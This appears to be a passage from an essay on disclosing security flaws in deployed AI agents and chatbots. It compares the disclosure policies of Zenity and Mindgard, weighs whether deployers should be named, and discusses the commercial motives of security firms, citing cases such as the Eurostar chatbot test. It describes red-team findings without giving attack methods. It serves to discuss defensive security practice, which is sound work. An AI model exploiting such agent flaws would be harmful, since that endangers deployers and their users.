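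The argument for withholding names fails once an attack has begun. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes a news report that at least one of the misconfigured sites was directing visitors to live malware. The criminals already knew about that site but its visitors did not, and until the site was corrected, a public warning that named it was the quickest way to keep visitors and their agents away. Likewise, if thieves are already using a fault in the booking platform, secrecy hides it only from people who could avoid it. The vendor and the researcher should then name the platform and tell deployers to switch off their agents, even though the warning will attract more thieves.

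### What research firms promise

Zenity and Mindgard often publish flaws in AI agents. Zenity's *Coordinated Disclosure Policy* and Mindgard's disclosure policy both let the firm decide whether to name a deployer.

| Subject | Zenity | Mindgard |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | The "vendor" | The organisation best placed to address the flaw |
| When it may publish | After 90 days or when a fix is out, whichever comes first | After 90 days in one passage, after 30 in another |
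| What it may publish | All or part of its findings, with a record of its attempts at contact if the vendor doesn't respond | Among other things, the impact, what the flaw affects and how to reproduce it |
| The company's side | Zenity is open to including a comment, even if the vendor denies that there is a flaw | No rule |
| Secrecy | Refuses any reporting channel that requires a confidentiality agreement | Findings made for paying customers follow the customer's contract |
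| Naming a deployer | No rule | No rule |

Zenity's terms are better for readers, who can compare the two accounts because the company's comment and the record of contacts appear in the same article. Readers of the Eurostar story had to put several news reports together to do that. But Zenity's policy requires it to approach only the vendor, and the company deploying an agent is often not the vendor. When Zenity tested a copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent, Microsoft received the report as the vendor. The policy did not entitle McKinsey to a warning or a chance to comment before its name appeared.

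Mindgard's wording covers deployers better, because the organisation best placed to address a flaw may well be the hotel chain. Its timing is less clear, and a company that receives a report from Mindgard would be wise to ask whether it has one month or three, because the policy doesn't settle this. Mindgard's research chief or another executive approves each publication, and lawyers review it only when the executives ask. A deployer worried about being described unfairly therefore depends on the judgement of a firm that benefits from attention.

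A short additional rule would deal with most of this. The firm could promise to give every company it intends to name about a week's notice before publication, to print a brief reply, and to state which company's mistake caused the flaw. This would take little effort and would catch some errors, though a hostile company might use the week to threaten legal action.

### The commercial motive

Pen Test Partners, Rein, Zenity and Mindgard all sell security services or products, and their published findings also serve as advertising. Zenity's disclosure policy ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Pandex was still in "stealth", meaning the start-up had not yet shown its product in public, and a study that reaches the technology press can make such a company better known. Even mldangelo, who found the Eurostar report exaggerated, works on a tool for testing AI systems.

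The motive probably affects which agents get tested and how researchers describe the results. A flaw in a famous company's chatbot gets more coverage than a worse flaw in a regional insurer's, so the published cases lean towards famous companies. A security firm also gains if readers mistake a possible harm for an actual one. Donald carefully separated what the test had proved from what might happen if Eurostar gave the chatbot more access, but some headlines left out that distinction.

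Whether the motive favours naming is less clear. A well-known name attracts readers, but a large retailer is also a possible customer, and a security company may not want to embarrass it. An anonymous account spares the retailer and still supports the sales argument, and nobody can contradict it. Mindgard's exclusion of paying customers has a similar effect. Clients that hire a tester ordinarily expect to control the results, and nothing suggests that Mindgard threatens anyone with publicity. But flaws at paying companies tend to stay private while those at other companies may become public, so the published record is a poor guide to which companies are careless.

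A finding can be true even when the company reporting it has something to sell. Paradox.ai, Microsoft and McKinsey all acted on private reports from outsiders before anyone published the findings, and two of those reports came from such companies. Readers can discount a report's claims about severity and its general conclusions while accepting the parts that the deployer has confirmed, which is much easier when the report names the deployer.

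Publicity also motivates testing that would not otherwise happen. Nobody commissioned the test of Eurostar's chatbot, and few hotel chains or railways offer bounties for flaws in their chatbots. If researchers could never name such companies, security firms would have less reason to test their agents and would spend the time on vendors that pay.
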